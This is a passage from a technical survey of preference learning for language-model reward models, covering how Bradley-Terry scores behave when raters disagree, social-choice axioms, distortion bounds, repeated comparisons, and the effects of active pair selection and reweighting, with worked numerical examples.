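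Researchers can distinguish cycles in one person's preferences from cycles created by pooling different people's votes only if the same people judge all three pairs among three responses to one prompt, more than once. Most preference datasets lack both this overlap and the repeated judgements. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) provides part of the overlap with Community Alignment, a dataset in which at least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts.

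## Theory of raters who disagree: what a single score recovers

When raters have different tastes, a Bradley-Terry fit still gives each response one score. These scores can put two responses in the wrong order even if every rater answers exactly as the model assumes. In the example below, 60% of raters prefer response A, and the other 40% have a stronger preference for response B.

| Group | Share of raters | Utility of A minus utility of B | Chance of choosing A |
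|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 2 | 88.1% |
| Second | 40% | −4 | 1.8% |
| Everyone | 100% | −0.4 (average) | 53.6% (average) |

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A by 2 units of utility and 40% prefer B by 4. A then wins 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.536 of the votes, so the fit puts A ahead by 0.14, the log-odds of 0.536. But B is better on average, because the mean utility gap (A minus B) is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4. More votes won't correct the order, because A's expected share stays at 53.6%. The votes would split the same way if everyone preferred A by 0.14.

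The error arises because the fit averages probabilities, which can't fall below zero however strong the preference. If the second group preferred B by 40 instead of 4, the average preference would favour B by 14.8, but A would still win 52.8% of the votes.

Calling B better on average assumes that a unit of utility means the same for everyone. But Bradley-Terry gaps measure how consistently raters choose. The second group's larger gap may mean that its members care more or just that they read more carefully, and the votes would be the same either way. If they care no more than the others do, their gap should count as 2, and A is ahead by 0.4 on average.

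### What the fitted score measures

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater received. They prove that with hidden context, Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by Borda count, the same average win rate that Heckel and colleagues used. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, all pairs are compared equally often, and each response has a separate, unrestricted score.

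This is because each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins in the best fit, as they did in the taste test. If all pairs come up equally often, a response with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO also follows Borda count.

The fitted ranking can therefore differ from the majority's preference. Suppose three raters rank A over B over C, two rank B over C over A, and nobody makes mistakes.

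| Pair | Actual share of votes | Share predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Suppose three raters value responses A, B and C at 3, 1 and 0, and two others value them at 0, 1 and 0.5. A majority prefers A to each of the others, and A also has the highest average utility, followed by B and then C. The fit still ranks B first, because B wins every vote against C and so has a higher average win rate than A, 70% against 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist. The fit can therefore fail to rank responses by average utility even when the majority in every pair favours the response with the higher average utility.

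Raters can also gain by lying. If the three who like A best claim to prefer C to B, B's average win rate drops to 40% and A comes first.

When raters answer without error, a response's Borda count reflects its place in each rater's own ranking and ignores how much more the rater values one response than another. In one simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, some items are worth a lot to half the population and nothing to the other half. There, an item worth 1.8 to one half and 0 to the other has an average utility of 0.9, but the same Borda count as an item worth 0.4 to everyone. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count, not the average utility.

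Their hypothetical case is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose including the information lowers utility by 1 unit for each of these users, who make up 80% of the total, and raises it by 10 for each of the other 20%. Average utility rises by 1.2, but only 20% of users prefer the answer with the information, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out.

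Hidden context can also come from the instructions. In the HH-RLHF dataset, raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each part and one on both. They tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher in 52% of cases, the harmlessness model in 4%, and the combined model in 25%. The combined model had no information about which instruction each rater had followed, so it learned a compromise between the two.

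### Axioms that the fit can break

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, judges voting rules by axioms instead of average utility. This avoids comparing utilities between people. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, applied two axioms to reward models:

- **Pareto optimality:** if every rater prefers one response to another, the reward model must rank it higher.
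- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to produce that ranking, it must do so.

The example with five raters breaks the second axiom. It can't break the first, because a response that everyone prefers to another always has the higher Borda count. But Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry can break both axioms when the reward is a weighted sum of features, even if every rater ranks every response.

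Their proof uses six responses, and the version below adds numbers and names for the features. Length is measured from an arbitrary zero point.

| Response | Length | Politeness | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.53 |
| A′ | 1.9 | 1 | 0.51 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.31 |
| B′ | 0.9 | 1 | 0.29 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.02 |

For 60% of raters, length has a weight of 1 and politeness a weight of 4. The other 40% give length a weight of −1 and politeness no weight. Everyone prefers C′ to C, the first group because it is more polite and the second because it is shorter. The best-fitting common weights are about 0.22 for length and 0.09 for politeness, and under them C′ scores below C. Most of the votes that determine these weights concern much larger differences between the A, B and C responses, so the one unanimous comparison has little influence. This result also violates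 majority consistency, because the first group is a majority and ranks C′ above C.

The failure comes from forcing two groups to share a few weights. The theorem covers the common practice of training only the last layer of a neural network, but not networks that can adjust their features, which have more freedom.

Ge and colleagues also describe a rule that satisfies both axioms. It builds a ranking from the top down. For each place, it considers the responses that some set of weights can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most others by majority, like a Copeland winner. The rule requires the majority's choice for every pair, which is hard to get from a dataset with one vote per pair. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm that accepts incomplete preferences and breaks the two axioms less often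 than a linear Bradley-Terry model.

### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the outcome can be for average utility. They assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a rater chooses A over B with the Bradley-Terry probability for a score gap of β(uA − uB). The number β sets how reliable raters are. If someone comparing a response worth 1 with a response worth 0 picks the wrong one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6. They then define

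distortion = highest achievable average utility / average utility that the method achieves

with unlimited votes and the population for which this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that in the worst case, people get half the utility they could have had.

Unlike RLHF, Nash learning from human feedback does not give responses scores. It estimates how often raters prefer each response to every other, then looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats more than half the time. In the Condorcet cycle of three responses, that mixture gives each response a probability of one third.

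| Method | Distortion | With β = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one vote per rater | At least D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)) | At least 2.34 |
| Nash learning | D | 2.34 |
| RLHF, free to move away from the starting model | More than D, at most D² | Between 2.34 and 5.5 |
| RLHF, kept close to the starting model | Grows at least exponentially with β | No general upper limit |

The distortion bound for Nash learning holds whether or not the model has to stay close to its starting point. RLHF does worse under that restriction partly because its scores depend on which pairs raters see, and for some ways of choosing pairs its distortion is unbounded.

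D is the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and β. If the curve were a straight line, D would be 1 and averaging probabilities would be the same as averaging utilities. The loss therefore comes from the same curvature that reversed the order in the 60/40 example. Nash learning doesn't correct that reversal, because with only two responses it also chooses the one that wins 53.6% of votes.

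No method can do better than D if each rater votes once. To see why, take 100 responses and β = 4.6. For 18.7% of raters, response A is worth 1 and the others nothing. For the remaining 81.3%, A is worth nothing and every other response is worth 0.1. A's average utility is 0.187, while that of every other response is 0.081. The minority almost always votes for A, but the majority votes against it only 61% of the time, so A wins half its votes. The other 99 responses also split their votes evenly, because all raters are indifferent between them. Since every vote is equally likely to go either way, adding raters does not help identify A. A method can only guess, and will nearly always choose a response with less than half the achievable utility.

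Two answers from the same person would help. If a rater's answers are independent given the rater's tastes, someone who chose A over B will choose A over C 61% of the time, because that person is more likely than average to belong to the minority. Someone who chose B over C will choose B over D only half the time. But RLHF and Nash learning ignore who gave which answer. Gölz and colleagues prove that the same bound applies to both methods, and to many other voting rules, however many questions each rater answers.

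Distortion describes the worst population, not a typical one, so a bound of 5.5 does not mean that existing models lose four fifths of the possible utility. The assumption that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 also limits how much any one person can care. Without some such limit, a tiny group with enormous utilities could make the ratio arbitrarily large.

### Asking the same rater again

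*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) shows that repeated answers can recover the order of average utility. To rank language models, Aiyer and Shao pick two models for each randomly chosen user and task, and ask for d comparisons of that pair. The share of wins gives some information about that user's choice probability, and therefore about the user's utility gap between the two models. These gaps can then be averaged across users.

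A gap can be estimated by the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses, but this is infinite whenever one side wins every time. Capping the estimates at the largest possible gap makes them finite but biased, because for a user with that gap an estimate can be too low but never too high. With d repeats per user, the bias shrinks only as 1/√d, so telling apart two models whose average utilities differ by Δ can take on the order of 1/Δ² repeats per user.

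One of their better estimators replaces the logarithms with sums of fractions. If the first model wins W of the d comparisons, then

estimated gap = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − W))

where a sum with no terms is zero. Three wins out of four give 0.83, and four out of four give 2.08. Dividing by β converts the result into utility. If p is the user's probability of choosing the first model, the average value of this estimate is

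(p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + … + (p^d − q^d)/d, with q = 1 − p

These are the first d terms of an infinite series that adds up to the log-odds. The missing terms shrink exponentially as d grows, so the required number of repeats is proportional to log(1/Δ). Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. The probability of any pattern of d answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most d, so two populations with the same averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d produce identically distributed data. The log-odds is not a polynomial, so their average preferences can be opposite.

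The table below gives the estimator's results for the 60/40 example. The last column shows the results if raters remember their first answer and repeat it.

| Answers per rater | Average estimate, independent answers | Average estimate, repeated from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 20 | −0.11 | 0.26 |
| 50 | −0.30 | 0.32 |
| Unlimited | −0.40 | Grows without limit |

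With independent answers, the estimate first puts B ahead at 12 answers per rater. The constant in the logarithmic rate depends on how large the gaps can be. By the bound in the proof, halving Δ adds at most about 6 repeats if no gap exceeds 2, but up to about 39 if gaps can reach 4.

A second estimator reduces the average number of repeats by stopping at random. It estimates the kth term of the series by checking whether one model won all of the first k comparisons, and it gives later terms more weight to compensate for users with whom it stopped earlier. In simulations with Δ between 0.06 and 0.002, it used an average of 1 to 2.24 answers per user. Some users still have to answer many times, and the number of users needed grows as 1/Δ² for both estimators.

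The last column of the table shows how much depends on the answers being independent. A rater who repeats an earlier choice from memory looks like someone with an extremely strong preference, so extra answers make the wrong order look more certain. Gölz and colleagues allow for this in their model, where a rater's answers to the same question can be perfectly correlated. A long delay between repeats would help. Having both models write new responses each time would also help, although the answers would then vary with the quality of those responses too. Aiyer and Shao tested their estimators only on simulated answers, some of them based on Arena votes. They note that Chatbot Arena's early data contained fewer than three votes per user.

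Even independent repeats measure consistency. Aiyer and Shao assume the same β for everyone, so a careful rater counts for more than a careless one with the same tastes.

### Telling types of rater apart

A developer could also use the votes to identify types of rater and fit a separate score for each type. Single votes on pairs are often not enough for this. If half the raters rank A over B over C and half rank them in reverse, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank B over A over C and the other half reverse that, or if everyone is indifferent. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises a similar problem, that a split vote can come from lasting differences between raters or from a forced choice between responses they consider equal.

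Asking each rater to rank all three responses separates these cases. The first population produces only the rankings ABC and CBA, the second only BAC and CAB, and the indifferent one all six. A ranking of three contains three pairwise answers from one person, so it shows which preferences the same person holds. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) argue that, for language models, rankings of three can identify the hidden types where pairs cannot. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) also describes rankings of at least three responses as necessary.

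That conclusion depends on allowing many possible kinds of population and on not knowing which answers came from the same person. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, prove that anonymous pairs are almost always sufficient if there are at least five items and exactly two types, each following the Bradley-Terry model. Five is the minimum because there must be at least as many probabilities as unknowns. Two types with n items have 2(n − 1) free scores and one unknown share, for 2n − 1 unknowns. The votes supply one probability per pair, or n(n − 1)/2. Four items give 7 unknowns but only 6 probabilities, while five give 9 unknowns and 10 probabilities.

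"Almost always" means that the exceptions make up a vanishingly small part of all possible combinations of scores and shares. Fang and colleagues call this generic identifiability, as opposed to strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions. Two equally large groups with exactly opposite scores are an exception, because every pair then splits evenly whatever the scores are. Real groups will never be exact opposites, but if they come close, all the probabilities are close to 50% and it takes a great many votes to tell the types apart. The theorem assumes that the probabilities are known exactly, so it can't be used to work out how many votes are needed. If raters have identifiers and each answers several questions, the links between each rater's answers provide the missing information without any rankings. Some methods that fit several rater types rely on this.

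### Majority cycles when there are many responses

A single score cannot match the majority on every pair if the majorities form a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that cycles are the only obstacle when no pair is tied, and that they become almost unavoidable as the number of responses grows. With at least three raters, each of whom ranks n responses at random, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

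1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n)

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂.

For three raters, the exponential rate can be calculated directly. Three people can rank three responses in 6³ = 216 ways, and 12 of these (5.6%) produce a cycle. If we divide n responses into separate groups of three, random rankings make the groups independent, so the chance that no group contains a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). The chance of a cycle is therefore at least 44% with 30 responses and 85% with 99. The true probabilities are higher because most sets of three responses span different groups, and these sets can also contain cycles.

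Real raters are unlikely to rank at random, so Liu and colleagues also allow some responses to be better than others. Each rater draws a ranking from the Luce model, which fills the places from the top, each time choosing among the remaining responses with probability proportional to their quality. If the qualities stay within fixed limits, the same kind of bound holds, with constants that depend on those limits and on the number of raters.

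The second result does not support their broad conclusion that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences. In the Luce model, the probability that one response beats another is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability, so one set of scores describes the whole population perfectly, and that population has no cycles. The cycles appear because a small panel's majority sometimes differs from the population's, and with enough pairs this is likely to happen for at least one of them. Asking more raters would remove the cycles, as long as the responses differ in quality. A developer who wants to predict the population's preferences is better off using the fitted scores than the panel's cyclic majorities.

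In the theorem, a cycle among three bad responses also counts as much as one among the best. A separate result shows that, with three raters, the chance that some response beats every other by majority falls roughly as 1/√n. Without such a winner, Nash learning spreads its probability over at least three responses, while RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the starting model puts it all on one. Liu and colleagues see this spread as a way to preserve minority preferences, though with a small panel some of it would come from who happened to be on the panel.

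### When one score is enough

A single score gives the right order if each rater's deviation from a response's average utility is drawn independently from the same distribution for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this under a mild condition that normal and uniform distributions meet. Raters may disagree a great deal, as long as they disagree equally about all responses and liking one response more than average does not predict liking another. The difference between two such deviations is symmetric, so strong feelings on one side balance those on the other. The 60/40 example lacks this symmetry because the minority feels twice as strongly.

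Weak preferences also make the problem smaller, because the logistic curve is nearly straight around zero. If both gaps in the 60/40 example shrink in proportion, Bradley-Terry agrees with the average and puts B first once the gaps are below about 1.3 and 2.6. A large majority helps too. If 90% of raters preferred A by 2, the average would favour B only if the other 10% preferred B by more than 18.

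Ignoring how strongly raters hold their preferences can be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and Borda count limits how much any one rater can influence the result. A developer who can release only one model also has to combine the raters' preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* recommends using the average reward across rater types, but learning that average requires information about the raters that anonymous votes do not contain.

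## What active selection does when the model is wrong

An active method changes how often raters see each pair. This affects only the precision of the scores if the Bradley-Terry model is right, but it also changes the scores themselves if the model is wrong. Collecting more votes does not undo that change.

### What the fit converges to

Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones, with each pair counting in proportion to how often raters judge it. For each pair, let p be the true probability that the first response wins, q the probability that the scores predict, and w the pair's share of the questions. With unlimited votes, the training loss is

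loss = constant + sum over pairs of w · [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The part in square brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals p and grows as q moves away from p. If some set of scores reproduces every p, those scores make every divergence zero, whatever the weights. Otherwise, fitting one pair more closely means fitting another less closely, and the weights determine which pairs the scores fit well.

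Pukdee and colleagues checked this in a simulation. They altered a set of Bradley-Terry probabilities so that no scores could reproduce them, but the best-fitting scores stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, training came close to those scores in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones, and much of the 6.6-point error would remain with any number of comparisons.

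### Three responses in the wrong order

Xing gives an example in which every majority is right but the fitted ranking is wrong. Responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. The raters' log-odds are e for A over B, e for A over C and 5e for B over C, where e is a small number. For log-odds this small, the divergence is about one eighth of the squared difference between true and fitted log-odds, so training becomes a weighted least-squares problem. With C's score set to zero, the scores a and b minimise

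w_AB(a − b − e)² + w_AC(a − e)² + w_BC(b − 5e)²

With equal weights, setting the two derivatives to zero gives 2a − b = 2e and 2b − a = 4e. Then a = 8e/3 and b = 10e/3, so B scores 2e/3 higher than A. B's clear wins over C raise its score enough to override the direct comparison, which favours A.

Other weights need no new equations. The cycle sum is e + 5e − e = 5e, and the fit has to spread this misfit over the three pairs in proportion to 1/w. The fitted lead of A over B is therefore

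e − 5e · (1/w_AB) / (1/w_AB + 1/w_AC + 1/w_BC)

If AB gets 60% of the questions and the other pairs get 20% each, the fraction is 1/7 and A leads by 2e/7, or about 0.29e. The last column below gives the solution to the full Bradley-Terry equations for e = 0.4, where the better response wins 60%, 60% and 88% of votes.

| Share of questions for AB, AC and BC | Lead of A over B, small e | Lead of A over B, e = 0.4 |
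|---|---|---|
| One third each | −0.67e | −0.12 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.29e | 0.18 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.23e | 0.16 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | −1.5e | −0.42 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | −4e | −1.60 |

A rule that favours even pairs might produce the third row, since AB and AC are closer to an even split than BC. Here active selection restores the correct order, which equal sampling gets wrong. The error is worse in the fourth row. A developer would get something similar by comparing new models mainly with one weak baseline, C. In the last row, nobody compares A with B. The order is then as wrong as it can be, although the scores fit the votes perfectly because the plan has no cycles.

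How much this matters depends on how far real votes are from a single scale. The cyclic share in this example is 31% with equal weights, but Xing measured only 4.2% in Chatbot Arena votes, so reweighting Arena's pairs would probably change few ranks. No comparable figure exists for individual responses to one prompt, which reward models score.

### Pairs that are even for different reasons

The log-odds in the example are out of proportion to the true values because raters see some differences more clearly than others. Xing models this with

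log-odds = η + β · Δ

Δ is the difference in value that a rater would find after careful evaluation. The attention multiplier β, which is never negative, measures how strongly that difference affects the choice. The default η covers influences unrelated to value, such as the order of the responses on the screen. In the example, η is zero and β is e for AB, e/2 for AC and 5e for BC. Xing takes the idea from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather only as much information as is worth the effort.

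Raters can split almost evenly on a pair because the two responses are equally good, or because one is much better in a way that is hard to see. Suppose one of two long answers about tax contains a calculation error that makes it worse by 4 points, but raters check so little of the arithmetic that β is 0.1. The log-odds of choosing the better answer are 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so it wins 60% of votes. Two answers that differ by only 0.4 points would give the same result if raters read them with full attention (β = 1). The Bradley-Terry model treats both pairs as close, which is the wrong conclusion when the hidden flaw is relevant to safety.

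No number of votes on the pair can distinguish the two cases, because the probability of a vote depends only on the total η + βΔ. Xing proves that if β and η can vary freely from pair to pair, any set of true values is compatible with the votes. A β that is the same for every pair is harmless because it only rescales the values. The cycle-sum test also misses some problems. If raters give every confident-sounding response the same bonus, the votes still fit one scale, even though the scores include the bonus.

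Vote entropy doesn't distinguish the cases either. Suppose response A is equally likely to be 2 points better or 2 points worse than B, and there is no default.

| Attention β | Chance of choosing the better response | Entropy of one vote | Information about which is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| 0.5 | 73% | 1 bit | 0.16 bits |
| 0.1 | 55% | 1 bit | 0.007 bits |
| 0 | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |

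In every row, the two outcomes of the vote are equally likely beforehand, but the information it provides ranges from almost half a bit to zero. With no default and a small β, one vote provides about β² · Var(Δ)/8 nats of information (a nat is 1.44 bits), where Var(Δ) is the variance of the possible differences. Halving the attention therefore cuts the information to a quarter, because the shift in the vote's probability is proportional to β, and information near an even split grows with the square of that shift.

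The same law limits how quickly anyone can find the better response. To decide between Δ = δ and Δ = −δ with an error rate of at most α, Xing proves that the number of votes must satisfy

n ≥ 2(1 − 2α)² / (βδ · tanh(βδ/2))

For δ = 2 and a 5% error rate, this requires at least 2 votes at full attention, 82 at β = 0.1 and about 8,100 at β = 0.01. A simple majority vote at β = 0.1 would take about 270 votes. A related bound covers several hypotheses and adaptively chosen queries. Under that bound, an active rule can look for pairs that raters see clearly, but their attention still limits how much it can learn from each pair.

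Response times might help to tell the cases apart. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The average time fell from 2.2 seconds for equally good bars to 1.4 seconds for the largest difference. Response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, while the choice carried only 0.0001 bits. The bars were fully visible, however, whereas a rater who skims a long answer and misses an error may decide quickly, so response times could be misleading for text.

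### Whether selection favours unreliable judgements

One argument against active selection is that it sends raters to the questions they answer worst. Raters most often reverse themselves on evenly matched pairs, and pairs with hidden differences end up in the same group. Mistakes on these pairs can also harm a reward model, since Wu found that swapping the labels of the closest pairs nearly eliminated a model's margin.

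Inconsistent answers alone don't support the argument, because random errors average out. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) simulated rankings with different amounts of noise. Choosing pairs by entropy gave the most accurate rankings at low and moderate noise. Choosing pairs likely to spread the estimated scores apart relative to their uncertainty did better only at the highest noise levels. At moderate noise, replacing 30% of the answers with coin flips had little effect on the ranking.

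Systematic distortion is more serious, but selection can reduce it as well as increase it. In Xing's example, the rule that favours evenly matched pairs corrects the ranking by sending raters to AB and AC, the two pairs with the lowest attention. Votes on those pairs favour the better item, though only weakly. BC distorts the scale because raters see the difference between B and C unusually clearly.

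Different numbers reverse the result. The true values are still 2, 1 and 0, but the log-odds are now 10e for A over B, 5e for B over C and only e for A over C, so the largest true difference is the hardest to see. The majority is still correct on every pair, and the cycle sum is 14e. Equal weights give the correct order, with B ahead of C by e/3. A rule that favours the most evenly split pair might give AC 60% of the questions and the other pairs 20% each. The fit then pulls A and C closer together and puts C above B by e.

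The argument therefore holds when the even pairs hide large differences, but not in general. A developer who sees only the votes cannot tell whether the pairs hide such differences.

### When information gain misjudges the noise

Defenders of active selection can reply that expected information gain already discounts noise, so a pair with a thousand evenly split votes gets almost no further questions, whether the responses are equal or raters can't see the difference. This is a good reply, at least for pairs with many votes, to the criticism that active rules keep selecting pairs whose votes are close to random.

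However, the discount is only as accurate as the noise formula behind it. Suppose the algorithm assumes full attention for the pair whose gap is either 2 or −2, when β is really 0.1. It calculates that a vote will provide 0.47 bits, but the vote actually provides 0.007, so it overvalues the question by a factor of about 65. It also updates too much on the answer. One vote raises the probability it assigns to the chosen response being better from 50% to 88%, although the vote is wrong 45% of the time. After ten votes, there is a 26% chance that it assigns a probability of at least 98% to the wrong response being better. It then calculates that an eleventh vote would add little information, so it switches to another pair. An algorithm that also allowed for gaps near zero would be less overconfident, but it would tend to miss the real difference between the responses and treat them as equally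 good.

*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) tested selection by information gain with a wrong model of preferences. Simulated people accepted or rejected gambles with one possible gain and one possible loss, and the algorithm chose 100 questions from a set of 200 gambles. Its model was expected utility theory, in which people weigh outcomes by their probabilities. When the simulated people followed this theory, the algorithm learned faster with information gain than with random selection. When they followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better, its predictions of their answers to the full set were systematically worse with information gain than with random selection, averaged over 1,000 simulations. The harm generally grew with the mismatch between the two theories.

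Overstating the noise in choices reduced the harm. In a simpler test with straight lines fitted to curved data, Sloman and colleagues found that this worked almost entirely by making the model's predictions less confident, rather than by changing which questions were selected. However, it slows learning when raters do pay attention. With an assumed β of 0.1, each vote in the example above would move the algorithm's estimate from 50% to only 55%, even if the rater had read both responses carefully.

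These simulations have a few parameters and don't show how large the effect is for reward models. They do offer another possible reason why the gains from active selection disappeared when Zhou and Bıyık replaced simulated answers with human ones.

### Reweighting the votes

A developer who has recorded each pair's selection probability can divide each vote's weight by it to recover the scores that equally frequent pairs would give. Chatbot Arena did this in 2024, and *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) uses the same correction for general classification problems. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) defines a score as the unweighted least-squares fit to the log-odds for each prompt, averaged over prompts, so that the score does not depend on which pairs the developer sampled.

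A fixed target makes results comparable between datasets, but it is not necessarily the right one. In Xing's example, equal weights put B above A. Reweighting the votes collected under the rule that favours even pairs would bring that mistake back.

Reweighting also reduces precision, because a few votes with large weights dominate the fit. If the weights average one, a common rule of thumb is that the effective number of votes is the actual number divided by the average squared weight. When votes are split 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 and weighted back to equal shares, their effective number is about 62% of the actual number. The loss can be far greater in larger pools. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 labels go to random pairs and the other 9,000 go to the 1% of pairs that an active rule favours. The weighted set then estimates an average over all pairs about as precisely as 1,010 random labels would, so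 the active labels add almost nothing to that estimate.

That calculation assumes that all votes are equally variable. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, show that weighting can even reduce variance if the rule favours the examples on which the model's loss is highest. They also derive weights for pools in which each example gets only one label. For the m-th of M labels from a pool of N, chosen with probability q, the weight is

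1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1) · q) − 1)

Under random selection, every weight is 1. Suppose instead that 1,000 examples are actively selected and labelled from a pool of 10,000. If the first example was ten times as likely as average to be chosen, its weight is 0.19.

In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, the weights improved linear regression but slightly worsened neural networks trained to classify small images. They attribute this to two errors that partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training examples too closely, so its training loss underestimates its loss on new examples. Active selection favours hard examples, which pushes the estimate up. The weights remove only the second error and leave the first uncorrected. The networks had about 80,000 parameters and were not trained on preference data, so whether large reward models behave the same way is an open question.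 Weights are a safer choice for evaluation, where the model is already fixed and cannot overfit the test labels.

### Keeping some questions random

Weights cannot correct for pairs that the algorithm would never choose. A rule that always takes the highest-valued pair gives every other pair a probability of zero. The usual solution is to choose a random pair with some small probability and follow the active rule otherwise. Jayasinghe and colleagues rely on this in their proof that Bradley-Terry scores converge to their true values under active selection, though the proof assumes that the model is right.

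Asking some questions at random reduces the number of labels that active selection saves. If active selection needs 33% fewer labels, each active label is worth about 1.5 random ones. Making 20% of the questions random would reduce the saving to about 28%, assuming the labels' contributions add up. This loss is modest, but a small random share also changes the fit only modestly, because the active questions still have most of the weight.

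Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, instead build representativeness into the acquisition function. Their error bound multiplies the misfit of the best available model by the largest ratio of a question's frequency in use to its frequency in training. If a kind of pair makes up 20% of real use but 2% of the training questions, the ratio is at least 10. In a test that fitted a straight line to curved data, penalising unrepresentative questions beat both random selection and plain information gain.

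But their best method also favours questions whose estimation error is likely to offset the model's own misfit. In two of three tests, none of which used preferences, it chose the least representative questions of all. The 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 split in Xing's example works in a similar way, because an uneven sample cancels a distortion in the votes. Choosing such a split reliably requires some idea of what the distortion is.

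### Testing on random pairs

A random test set that the algorithm never trains on shows whether selection has done harm. Statistics computed from the actively chosen votes are a poor substitute. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite Bramley's warning that adaptive pairing in school assessment inflates the standard reliability score, which estimates how much of the spread in scores reflects real differences.

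With 1,000 random pairs and an accuracy around 70%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. In Xing's example with e = 0.4, the correct order predicts 69% of votes on equally frequent pairs and the wrong order 63%, so a test of this size would reveal the error if the developer looks at accuracy or at each pair separately. Average log loss would not reveal it, because the theorem of Pukdee and colleagues implies that the equal-weight fit with B on top has the lowest average log loss that any scores can reach on such a test. In a project with 10,000 labels, the test set uses a tenth of the labels, although the developer can reuse it to compare selection rules.

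If raters overlook a difference in training, they will overlook it in the test too. Finding such differences requires better judgements on at least some of the test pairs, either from experts or from raters who have more time or a fact-checking tool. These judgements can be worth the extra time or money because information grows with the square of attention. If a rater who takes three times as long gives twice as much attention to a hidden difference, each label carries about four times the information, and each minute of work yields about a third more.

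## Methods that model the raters, and how they have been tested

Many of the errors in the last three sections come from fitting one score per response when raters' answers don't follow from a single score. A developer can add parameters for the raters, give up the single score, or ask raters for more than a choice. But the developer has to estimate every added parameter from the same votes. The table shows the number of free parameters in each model for 100 responses and 40 raters, if every response has its own scores.

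| Model | What it allows for | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | One scale, equally reliable raters | 99 |
| One reliability per rater | Raters who guess or skim | 139 |
| Mixture of three types | Groups with different tastes | 299 |
| Three shared scores, weighted for each rater | Individual blends of common tastes | 377 |
| Separate scores for each rater | Unrelated tastes | 3,960 |
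| One probability per pair | Cycles | 4,950 |

### Rater reliability

The smallest addition is one number per rater. Some models multiply the score gap by a reliability β:

P(A beats B) = σ(β · (sA − sB))

where σ is the logistic function. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, instead assume that a rater follows Bradley-Terry with probability q and otherwise flips a coin:

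P(A beats B) = q · σ(sA − sB) + (1 − q)/2

When the gap is 1, a rater with β = 0.5 and a rater with q = 0.5 both choose the better response 62% of the time. When the gap is 4, the first does so 88% of the time and the second 74%, because the second answers half the comparisons without reading and guesses on those however large the gap is. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, which is equivalent to setting q to 0.9 for every rater.

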